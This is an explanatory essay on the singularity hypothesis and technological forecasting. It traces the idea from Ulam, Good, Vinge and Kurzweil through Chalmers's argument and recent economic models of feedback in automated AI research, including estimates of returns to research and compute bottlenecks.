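# The singularity hypothesis and the difficulty of forecasting technology

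## What is a technological singularity, and what does a technological forecast claim?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period of change so fast that human affairs as we know them could not continue. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that such a period will occur. In its best-known version, the cause is artificial intelligence (AI). Once AI systems can design better AI systems, each generation would help build the next. This loop, called recursive self-improvement, would greatly speed up AI progress, producing an "intelligence explosion". Much technological forecasting relies on extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past data and extending it. An intelligence explosion would make such forecasts unreliable because progress would no longer follow the curve.

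The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity (*Machines of Loving Grace*, 2025). The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam first applied the term to technology in print in *John von Neumann* (1958), a memoir of his friend. He recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". He wrote only one sentence about the idea and gave neither a cause nor a date.

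The statistician I. J. Good proposed a cause for the singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so he expected the first such machine to design better ones and set off an intelligence explosion.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made "singularity" the name of the idea. In a January 1983 piece in the magazine *Omni*, reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will pass through a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Vinge (1993) argued for the idea at greater length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA symposium, and gave a date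 for the singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then brought the idea to a wide public. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) based it on a "law of accelerating returns", under which each advance in technology speeds up the next, and chose the year 2045.

### Three meanings under one word

These four men were not all talking about the same thing. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge himself saw the creation of something smarter than people as the essence of the singularity. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg counted nine meanings in the literature and sorted the main ones into three groups. In the first, a singularity is a general acceleration of change in technology, the economy, and the life that depends on them. In the second, it is a point beyond which people today cannot predict the future. In the third, it is Good's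 intelligence explosion.

Any of the three can hold without the others. Technological growth can accelerate without intelligent machines. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg reviews, a larger population contains more talented people, who improve technology, and better technology supports a still larger population, so growth keeps speeding up. Acceleration also doesn't have to make the future unpredictable. Kurzweil describes the 2030s and 2040s in some detail, so he evidently doesn't think prediction becomes impossible once machines overtake people.

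A limit to prediction, in turn, can arrive with no acceleration at all. Sandberg calls one such case a linear takeover. Human intelligence stays constant, machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year, and at some point the lines cross. If Vinge is right that nobody can foresee what greater minds will do, the horizon lies at the crossing, yet the machines improved no faster in that year than in any other. (To onlookers it might still feel like a jump. People are better at telling apart intelligences near their own level than intelligences far below it, so they could miss most of the climb.)

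An intelligence explosion could follow decades of slow progress, since its trigger is a machine's skill at designing machines. It also need not make forecasting completely impossible. Good expected an explosion and still made a claim about what would come after it. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

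It matters which meaning is intended, because evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. A chart of ever cheaper computing supports the first meaning but has no direct bearing on whether AI systems can improve their own design, which the third requires. As Sandberg points out, Vinge's 1993 essay draws on several of the meanings at once. Much of the later writing does too. From here on, "singularity hypothesis" means the version with an intelligence explosion unless stated otherwise.

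### The dates, and how they have fared

Vinge, Kurzweil and Good each put a date on his forecast. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did, so his forecast failed.

In his March 1993 abstract, Vinge expected the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", or by March 2023. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the last thirty years, so Vinge avoided the ambiguity of a relative date by also naming calendar years. He would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030, and he expected the human era to end shortly afterwards. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, told an audience of AI researchers that he stood by this schedule. Greater-than-human intelligence was not created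 before 2005, and the later bound is a little over four years away.

He based the window largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware over the preceding decades. This is a little odd, because he extended a trend to date the moment when extending trends would stop working. It isn't contradictory, since a trend can hold until it breaks, but the date is only as good as the hardware curve and the assumption that hardware was the main thing missing.

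Kurzweil's date of 2045 is still further off. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* lists the steps he took to reach it. He predicted that by the mid-2040s, the computing capacity people produce in a single year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He didn't count the changes of the early 2030s as a singularity because they would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. His date therefore depends on both a computing trend and his judgement of how much expansion is enough.

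Kurzweil has kept the date at 2045, though what he expects by then may have changed slightly. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as expecting people to multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by that year through merging with AI. According to the publisher's description of his 2024 sequel, he expects a millionfold gain by the same year. The second figure is a thousand times smaller, but it is hard to say whether the forecast has changed, since nobody has defined how to measure either gain.

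### Whether it will happen, and when

Good argued that if somebody builds a machine that is better than people at designing machines, an explosion follows. This argument doesn't include a date, so the failure of the date he predicted doesn't directly count against it. Someone can accept the argument and think such a machine is three centuries away, or expect the machine by 2030 and doubt that an explosion will follow.

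The two claims are not quite independent, though. Suppose that a person in 1965 gave an 80 percent chance to an ultraintelligent machine ever coming, and a two-in-three chance that, if it came at all, it would come by 2000. (These figures are illustrative, not Good's.) Together they imply a 53 percent chance by 2000, which is about what "more probable than not" means. If the century ends without the machine, the remaining outcomes are "later", which had a 27 percent chance, and "never", which had 20 percent. The person's confidence that the machine will ever come should then fall from 80 percent to 27 out of 47, or about 57 percent. A missed deadline is therefore some evidence against the machine ever coming, and it is stronger evidence the more firmly the person had expected the machine on time, but it does not affect the conditional.

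Vinge separated these questions better than most of his readers did. Even in 1993 he allowed that the Singularity might not happen. Some people at a 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than most scientists supposed. If so, the computers of the day might have been as much as ten orders of magnitude short of the brain, and Vinge guessed that hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up". *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) describes another way it could fail, the Age of Failed Dreams. In this scenario, programmers never learn to write the software, large automation projects collapse, customers lose interest in faster chips that they cannot use, and manufacturers stop improving them, though no physical barrier prevents further progress. By 2040 elderly enthusiasts are asking where the Singularity went. Vinge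 still regarded the Singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, but he described what its absence would look like, which many believers and sceptics have not done.

Quiggin (2026), a sceptic, jokes in *The Singularity has been postponed* that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is twenty years away. The joke, which concerns only timing, has some justice as a remark about enthusiasts in general, and it repeats Platt's complaint. It fits Vinge and Kurzweil less well, because both named a year and kept to it.

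### What a forecast has to contain

A technological forecast is a statement of what a technology will be able to do by a given date. People can check it only if it includes a capability, a date, a probability, and a test of whether it came true.

Everyday forecasts often include an event, a date, a probability and a test, even if they don't appear to. Von Neumann, for instance, eagerly forecast politics. Ulam remembered von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War and the events leading to it as mostly right to an amazing degree. After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to happen almost immediately, but it did not come. His forecast had an event, a rough date and a rough probability, and it was easy to test because no one could have overlooked the calamity.

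It is not obvious how to tell whether a forecast of superhuman intelligence has come true. Good named a capability, a date and a probability above one half, but no test. Vinge gave a range of dates, with only the word "surprised" to indicate how probable he thought it was. He also didn't say how people would recognise greater-than-human intelligence in a machine that was better than they are at some things and worse at others. Kurzweil's date of 2045 is the most exact of the three, but the event he predicted is the least clearly defined. These gaps make it possible to score the forecasts generously. In 2010 Kurzweil put the accuracy of his own predictions at 86 percent, while *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates are much lower. Some of the difference may come from disagreement about what he had predicted.

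The gap also allows people to claim that the singularity has already happened. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world was in the singularity. He may well be right if he means that technology is changing quickly. But most human affairs continue much as before, so the world does not seem to have reached the singularity Ulam reported, a point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

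Kurzweil often repeats the prediction, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, that a machine will manage "everything that any human being can do" by 2029. This names a year but describes the capability only vaguely. A version that somebody could score might read as follows:

> There is a 70 percent probability that, by 31 December 2029, a single AI system will complete at least 95 of 100 computer-based tasks without human help. An independent panel will draw the tasks at random from 100 different occupations. Judges who do not know which work the AI system produced must rate its work at least equal to that of an experienced professional. The panel will publish the result by 31 March 2030.

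The 70 percent and the other numbers are made up. The exercise is useful mostly because it forces decisions about what the forecast means. Here, "everything" becomes a hundred tasks that people do at a computer, which excludes plumbing and surgery. "Any human being" could have meant the best person alive in each field, but here it means an experienced professional, who is much easier to match. Kurzweil could fairly object that he meant more than this. Making the forecast checkable also makes it narrower than what people cared about, so a system might pass in 2029 and still fall short of what he promised.

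If a forecaster gives the system a 70 percent chance of passing the trial and it fails, the failure doesn't prove him wrong, because he gave it a 30 percent chance. Only a collection of such forecasts can show whether the events he gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time.

### Four ways to grow

Most of the dates above depend on an assumption about the shape of growth, and four shapes are common. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, so the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Logistic growth looks exponential at first and then levels off below a ceiling, forming an S-shaped curve.

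In the table all four start at 1 and reach 2 in year 10. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 19 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 20 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | no finite value | 3.6 |
| 40 | 5 | 16 | – | 7.4 |
| 60 | 7 | 64 | – | 9.4 |

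A forecaster looking back over the data in year 10 can barely tell the columns apart. The figures for year 5 run from 1.3 to 1.5, and a measurement error of a tenth could account for the difference. By year 19, the hyperbolic quantity is nearly seven times the linear one. It doubles first in ten years, then in five, then in two and a half, and so on, so all its doublings happen within twenty years.

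Three of the four shapes come out of one equation, which Sandberg takes from the economics of growth:

X′ = g·X^φ

Here X is the quantity that grows, such as technological knowledge, X′ is the speed at which it grows, and g is a constant. The exponent φ expresses how strongly the existing stock of X speeds up further growth. With φ = 0, the stock has no effect and growth is linear. With φ = 1, the speed is proportional to the stock and growth is exponential. With any φ above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and the table uses φ = 2. The logistic curve follows X′ = r(K − X)X, where r is another constant and K is the ceiling. As X approaches K, K − X approaches zero and growth stops.

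An equation can describe growth well for a long time and then stop applying near the date when it predicts an infinite value, because something the modeller left out begins to matter. Sandberg therefore thinks that some economists he cites are too quick to reject every φ above 1 on the ground that no real quantity becomes infinite. On this view, the infinity is a sign that the growth regime must change around that date, so the fact that nothing grows without bound is not enough reason to dismiss the singularity hypothesis. But the change need not be an explosion. World population followed a roughly hyperbolic path, in line with Kremer's model, until its growth slowed in the 1970s.

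## How would an intelligence explosion work?

A growth equation with an exponent above 1 describes an explosion, but it gives no reason to think that AI progress has such an exponent. Good's argument offers a reason, in six steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could.
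4. People will have designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it could design a machine better than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to that machine, and to each one after it.
6. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good wrote down only steps 1, 2, 3 and 6. The philosopher David Chalmers filled in steps 4 and 5 in *The Singularity* (2010). Step 4 is sounder than it may look. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so the best machine they can design is at least as good. If that first machine can design a better machine than people can, it can design one better than itself.

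Step 6 does not follow from steps 1 to 5. Those steps give a sequence of machines, each better than the last, but such a sequence can rise forever and still stay below a fixed limit. In an example from Chalmers, one generation brings a 10 percent increase in intelligence, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on. However long this continues, no machine will be more than about 21 percent above the starting point.

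Good asserted that there would be an intelligence explosion without justifying the claim. In 1965 he wrote that one would "unquestionably" happen, and six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a lecture at an IBM research centre, he had said that one would "clearly" occur (Good, 1959). The lecture has the advantage of assuming less at the start than the famous 1965 essay, because the machine only has to be good enough to design a better machine and could be hopeless at everything else. Chalmers also allows for a loop that starts below the human level, in a system that has poor general intelligence but can improve itself.

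### Chalmers's version

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that an opponent would have to say which part was wrong. In his terms, AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues, on the condition that no "defeater" gets in the way:

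1. People will create AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So AI++ will also arrive within centuries, give or take.

These periods are so long that the argument is of little use for predicting dates. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a general lack of interest. Chalmers thought the last two kinds, in which people or machines choose not to go on, were the most likely. His conclusion is that an explosion will happen if no defeater occurs, so a reader can accept it and still expect no explosion.

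Premise 2 depends on how the first AI is created. Chalmers's argument requires a method that people can extend to create more intelligent AI. Machine learning probably qualifies, since engineers can improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer. Copying a human brain into a computer might not, because a more faithful copy would be no more intelligent than the original brain.

Premise 3 contains Good's loop, and Chalmers states the assumption behind it, which Good left implicit. He calls it the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He describes this as the most crucial assumption in the argument. The thesis only has to hold until AI++ is reached. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, which is one threshold he suggests, 49 generations of 10 percent gains are enough.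 But until then, each gain has to produce another of about the same size. If the gains are 10, 5 and 2.5 percent and keep halving, the threshold is never reached.

Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing people. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is small on the scale of possible minds, yet Turing designs a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. This shows that a somewhat better designer can get much further from the same starting point. But premise 3 requires that the next designer, who starts from the computer, will find an equally large improvement within reach, and Turing's example has no bearing on that. As a fallback, Chalmers says that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would produce some of the same effects.

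There is also no agreed scale for saying that one machine is 10 percent more intelligent than another, and whether the argument works depends on the scale. Chalmers says that if the argument succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled version, such as the logarithm of the first. He recommends using only scales that match people's intuitive sense of intelligence, or replacing intelligence with a narrower ability, such as programming, that might amplify itself.

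### Why feedback is not enough

The proportionality thesis can fail even if better machines are better designers. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) explains that researchers make the easiest improvements first, so each later one takes more ability and work. Positive feedback, in which greater intelligence speeds up the search for still greater intelligence, therefore doesn't establish that there would be an explosion. Intelligence has to grow faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. If a research team becomes twice as able but its next problem is three times as hard, its progress slows down.

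Computer chips are a case of feedback without an explosion. Better chips run better design tools, and engineers use the tools to design better chips. This loop has existed for decades, and for most of that time chips improved at a roughly steady exponential rate. (People did most of the designing, however, so the loop was weak. An AI system that did all the research on its successor would close it much more tightly.)

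Bostrom also suggested avoiding the problem of measuring intelligence by considering quantity instead. If somebody copied a human mind into a computer, making another copy might take minutes or hours. The number of skilled workers could then grow as fast as the supply of computing allowed, even if no copy were cleverer than the original. Most recent models of an intelligence explosion similarly count how many researchers a stock of chips can run.

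### The feedback equation

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, set the growth of ability against the growth of difficulty in a single equation. It comes from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is effective research labour, or the number of expert researchers the workforce is equivalent to.

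The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to research labour. Doubling E multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, the speed less than doubles, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way.

The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With a fixed workforce, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β. If β is 1, a team that improves its software by 10 percent a year will manage only 5 percent a year once the software is twice as good.

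There is no feedback loop yet, because E could be a staff of people. In that case, software quality A can keep growing at a steady exponential rate only if the staff also grows at a steady rate, and A then grows λ/β times as fast as the staff. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort. If r is 1.4 and the number of researchers grows by 10 percent a year, software quality eventually grows by about 14 percent a year. Economists can therefore try to estimate r from the history of a field that has not yet been automated.

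When AI systems do all the research, improvements in AI feed back into the research effort. For a fixed stock of chips, Chan and colleagues set E = kA, where k is a constant. This is easiest to justify if A measures how efficiently the software runs, because when each AI researcher needs half as much computing, the same chips can run twice as many. It is harder to justify if A measures how capable the systems are, because Chan and colleagues then have to assume that doubling A is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, which they admit is questionable. For instance, it may be that no number of mediocre researchers can match one genius, in which case the gain in capability would be worth more than the equation implies.

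The philosopher Toby Ord observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that a model in which A stands for efficiency describes a labour explosion more than an intelligence explosion. He still thinks the model is useful as a rough lower bound, because AI researchers could also spend some of their effort on becoming more intelligent.

Putting kA in place of E gives

dA/dt = c · A^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β

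and c is another constant. This is the growth equation that Sandberg reviewed, with 1 + ε in place of φ. When λ is larger than β, ε is positive and r is above 1, so "r is above 1" and "the exponent is above 1" are the same condition. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + ε. For the values in the example below both numbers happen to be 1.39, which makes them very easy to confuse.)

If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the growing workforce can make up for. Software keeps improving and the number of AI researchers keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. This is Bostrom's objection in mathematical form, since there is positive feedback but no explosion.

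If r is exactly 1, the growing workforce and the growing difficulty cancel out. Every doubling takes the same time, and progress is exponential.

If r is above 1, the workforce grows more than enough to offset the rising difficulty of research. Each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so growth is hyperbolic.

This assumes full automation, which hasn't happened. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its AI systems completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. As long as people still do an essential part of the work, doubling A does not double E, so the loop is weaker than the equation implies.

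### A worked example

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three subfields of AI research. These values give ε = 0.39 and r = 1.39. The estimates are very uncertain, and the values here only illustrate how the equation behaves.

Suppose that software quality doubles. The workforce doubles with it, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.40, or 2.64. But ideas also become harder to find, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^−1.01, or 0.50. Together these multiply it by 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 0.76 (1/1.31) times as long as the first.

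Now suppose that software initially improves at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months. By one recent estimate, better software alone has been doubling the efficiency of AI training at roughly this pace. The first doubling takes only about 3.9 months because growth speeds up during it. The second takes 3.0 months and the third 2.3. The table compares this case with two others that start at the same growth rate. In one, r is 1. In the other, β is still 1.01 but λ is only 0.62, so r is 0.61.

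| Doublings completed | Software quality | Months elapsed, r = 1.39 | Months elapsed, r = 1 | Months elapsed, r = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 11.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 9.2 | 13.5 | 20.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 11.0 | 18.0 | 32.4 |
| 5 | 32 | 12.3 | 22.5 | 47.7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 15.5 | 45.0 | 232 |
| infinitely many | infinite | 16.6 | never | never |

With r at 1.39, doubling times shrink so quickly that any number of doublings would fit within about 16.6 months. With r at 0.61, each doubling takes 1.31 times as long as the last, and the tenth alone takes almost five years. Both cases assume full automation and a workforce that grows with every improvement.

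The figure of 16.6 months depends on what "doubling every 4.5 months" means. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling itself takes 4.5 months. Under that assumption and with the same r, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, a mathematical study, that the curve becomes infinite after 19.0 months.

The ratio of λ to β, r, determines whether progress accelerates, but the date also depends on how fast progress accelerates, which is determined by the difference between λ and β. If both are half as large, r is still 1.39, but the curve takes 33 months to become infinite instead of 16.6. The smaller values may be more plausible, since a λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. As Ord explains, economists usually take λ to be no greater than 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate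 some of one another's results.

The example could also be too slow, because it begins at today's pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could generate on the order of ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a model uses half a million tokens to do one researcher's day of work. That is enough for an automated workforce of about 20 million researchers, to within a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. The leading companies employ thousands. If automation added even a small part of this workforce, progress might already be faster than one doubling every 4.5 months when the loop closed, and the sequence would be shorter.

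### What the infinity means

After 15 months, the growth rate in the example is ten times what it was at the start, so progress that would originally have taken a year takes about five weeks. Software quality has risen about 370-fold, and it would have to rise from there to infinity in the remaining seven weeks. By the twentieth doubling, it would be doubling every 17 hours.

Chan and colleagues say that the model breaks down in the limit, since researchers must solve some problems in sequence and chip speed is limited. r must eventually fall below 1, because physics and the theory of computation limit how good software can become. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in the infinite value. It marks where the model stops applying, as in Sandberg's reading of such equations, and is not a prediction.

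A hyperbolic curve could still describe most of what people care about, even if it fits for only a short time. Ord points out that it could fit over an enormous range of capability, because capability would grow so much in that time.

How far software improves depends on where progress levels off, which r does not measure. r can be above 1 for a while whether software ends up ten times better or a million times better. Ord lists several possible limits: the best possible use of silicon chips, the best possible neural network, gaps in the training data, or some weakness in the first system that later ones inherit. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that friction in natural systems usually slows such growth long before any singularity, turning the curve into an S. They say nobody knows where friction would begin in automated AI research.

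### Solomonoff's model

Genewein and colleagues credit Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, with first discussing hyperbolic growth in AI self-improvement, in a 1985 article called "The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence". His model concerned chips. Computing speed had been doubling at regular intervals, and human engineers did the work. Suppose that AI systems take over the engineering, and that the first doubling of speed takes them two years. The AI engineers now run twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three, and the total never exceeds four years:

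2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

In the feedback equation, Solomonoff's model corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, so twice the engineering labour gives twice the progress, and better chips never get harder to invent. That is why each of his doublings takes half as long as the last, while each doubling in the worked example takes three quarters as long. The model's weakness is setting β to zero. Ord points out that the semiconductor industry needed more and more researchers and money to sustain the doublings. The later equation's main addition is β, which accounts for this growing difficulty.

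The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the loop can finish in finite time without exponential improvement. Suppose the first generation of machines takes two years, and speed grows as the square of the generation number, so that the tenth generation is a hundred times as fast as the first. The generations then take 2, 2/4, 2/9, 2/16 years and so on, which add up to less than 3.3 years however many generations there are. If speed grows only in proportion to the generation number, so that the tenth generation is ten times as fast as the first, they take 2, 2/2, 2/3, 2/4 years and so on. These times add up without limit, so no explosion follows.

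Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion. Solomonoff's engineers work faster but never become better at their work. If they could not solve a problem in a thousand years, they still could not solve it by doing a thousand years of work in an afternoon. Either explosion could happen without the other, but they reinforce each other. Chalmers imagines a machine that, after two years of work as it experiences them, produces another that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. If each new machine could do the same indefinitely, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within four years.

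### Loops through software and loops through chips

A faster chip can't speed up research until it has been manufactured, which takes engineers, machinery and often a new factory, so a feedback loop that runs through hardware has delays of years. A loop that relies only on software avoids these delays. If an AI system finds a way to make its successor run on half the computing power, the company can use the improvement almost at once, on chips it already owns. Chan and colleagues focus on software mainly for this reason and because AI systems are getting better at AI research.

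Feedback loops also vary in length, as Ord shows. AI systems could redesign a scaffold, the program that gives a model tools and instructions, in seconds. Improving pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, takes months. Developing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the most advanced chips, could take decades. The fast loops are the least powerful. A model that keeps rewriting its own scaffold will soon run out of useful changes, because the model itself stays the same.

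The length of the loop matters because the feedback equation has no delay, so every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next. If each trip round the loop takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number of trips fit into a year. Since each brings a finite improvement, however large, software quality cannot become infinite in that time. Solomonoff's model avoids this limit only because its loop keeps getting shorter, with no minimum length.

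Growth could still be extremely fast. Li and colleagues studied a version of the equation in which improvements reach the workforce only after a fixed delay. With r above 1, the total number of doublings eventually grows by a factor of r each delay period. With r = 1.39, software that had doubled 100 times would have doubled about 139 times after one delay and about 193 times after two. A five-year delay would leave time for elections between steps, but with a one-week delay the growth would be hard to distinguish from an explosion.

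In the worked example, the delay might begin to matter by the third doubling, which takes less than three months. Training a leading model can now take that long or longer. An AI company could get some improvements without a new training run, for instance by making a finished model cheaper to run or by training it a little further. But if most improvements needed a full run, the equation would stop fitting within the first year.

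Ord thinks such a floor is likely and expects any explosion to pass through several phases. Progress would start as an exponential at the speed of human research. It would accelerate as automation shortened the loop, settle into a faster exponential once the loop could get no shorter, and then level off.

New chips would also make a software explosion more likely. The constant k in E = kA depends on the amount of computing available, so it stays constant only while the stock of chips does. If r is below 1 and the stock is fixed, each doubling takes longer than the last. If the stock instead grows exponentially, the doubling time approaches a fixed length, and software improves exponentially for as long as that growth continues. If AI systems also sped up the design and manufacture of chips, the stock would become part of the feedback loop. Progress in software and hardware together could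 then accelerate even if software alone would not, though it could not outpace chip production for long.

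## Does the evidence point to an explosion or to a slowdown?

Economists' estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, the value above which fully automated research would accelerate. Much of the disagreement comes from how they treat computing power.

### Diminishing returns

Research has become much harder in many fields. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research yielded more than forty US-approved drugs. By the 2000s, it yielded fewer than one. The chip industry doubled chip capacity every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by the end each doubling took about eighteen times as much research effort as at the start. Thorstad adds that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem itself, whoever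 works on it.

The chip figures don't show that r is below 1, though. At that pace, capacity doubled about 21 times in 43 years. Research effort rose eighteenfold, which is only about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of capacity, so r was about 5. If the chips had done the research themselves, and the workforce had grown in step with their capacity, progress would have accelerated even though every step was harder than the last. (Effort here includes equipment as well as people. Adding people alone would give a lower r.)

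Most of the debate about AI software relies on estimates from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They studied computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. They measured output by software efficiency, which triples if this year's methods reach last year's performance with a third of the computing. They measured input by the number of research papers published in the field each year. They started from deliberately vague assumptions about the parameters and calculated which values fitted the data best.

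The central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. At 1.9, doubling the research effort eventually makes software 3.7 times as efficient. The 90 percent interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71, so they allow either an explosion or a clear slowdown.

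These intervals understate the uncertainty because the data are poor. Counting papers on language misses work that language researchers borrowed from other fields. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had no yearly record of software quality, only an average growth rate, so they had to assume steady progress. Chan and colleagues point out that the historical data come from years when computing grew very fast, and that some software improvements only help at large scale. Part of what looks like better software may therefore be the effect of more chips, in which case r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing. On the other hand, most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, and including these could raise r.

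As a check, Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure of input, based on OpenAI's staff and computing between 2022 and 2025. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold, spending on computing about 3.7-fold, and the efficiency of language models about threefold. They gave computing two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of the research budget. With these figures, r for language models is about 0.96, just below the threshold, compared with 1.9 under the first measure. This estimate may be too low, since OpenAI also benefits from outside research that the measure leaves out, and academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's.

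### Research without more computers

An AI company has to train a model to test an idea for a better training method, and that takes computing power. In a software explosion, the number of AI researchers grows rapidly while the stock of chips stays the same, so each researcher has less and less computing power for experiments.

Ho and Whitfill calculated how much this could lower their own estimates. If computing contributes two thirds of research output, and extra labour can only partly make up for a shortage of computing, the effective r is a third of the original. The central estimates fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and even the top of the interval for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.07, which would make an explosion very unlikely.

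This calculation assumes a particular middle case, in which labour can replace computing to a moderate degree. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far it can. The quantity they estimated is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how strongly companies change their mix of computing and staff when relative prices change. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, and companies respond by using 2 percent more computing per employee, the elasticity is 2. A high value means that one input can easily stand in for the other. At zero they only work in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses. The condition for an explosion changes completely with the elasticity:

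| Elasticity | Relation between labour and computing | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Good substitutes | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Partial substitutes | r times labour's share above 1 (r above 3 if the share is a third) |
| Below 1 | Complements | Ideas that become easier to find as software improves |

If the last requirement held, a fixed staff of human researchers could also cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this requirement fairly implausible.

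One study used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily labour and computing can replace each other in AI research. With computing itself as the input, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which suggests that the two are very good substitutes. A second estimate assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, and replaced computing with the number of such experiments a company could run. The elasticity was then −0.10, which is impossible in theory but indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

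The same data support opposite conclusions depending on whether the input is measured in units of computing or in experiments near the size of the largest models, because the prices of the two moved in opposite directions. Over the decade, AI companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing. A unit of computing became much cheaper relative to wages, which suggests the companies were using more computing in place of labor. But the largest models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive relative to wages, and spending a larger share on experiments as their price rose suggests that the companies couldn't replace them with labor.

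Adding the size of the largest models to the calculation changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if computing alone were the right input. This favors the version with large experiments, but that version has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, the ratio that one news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong.

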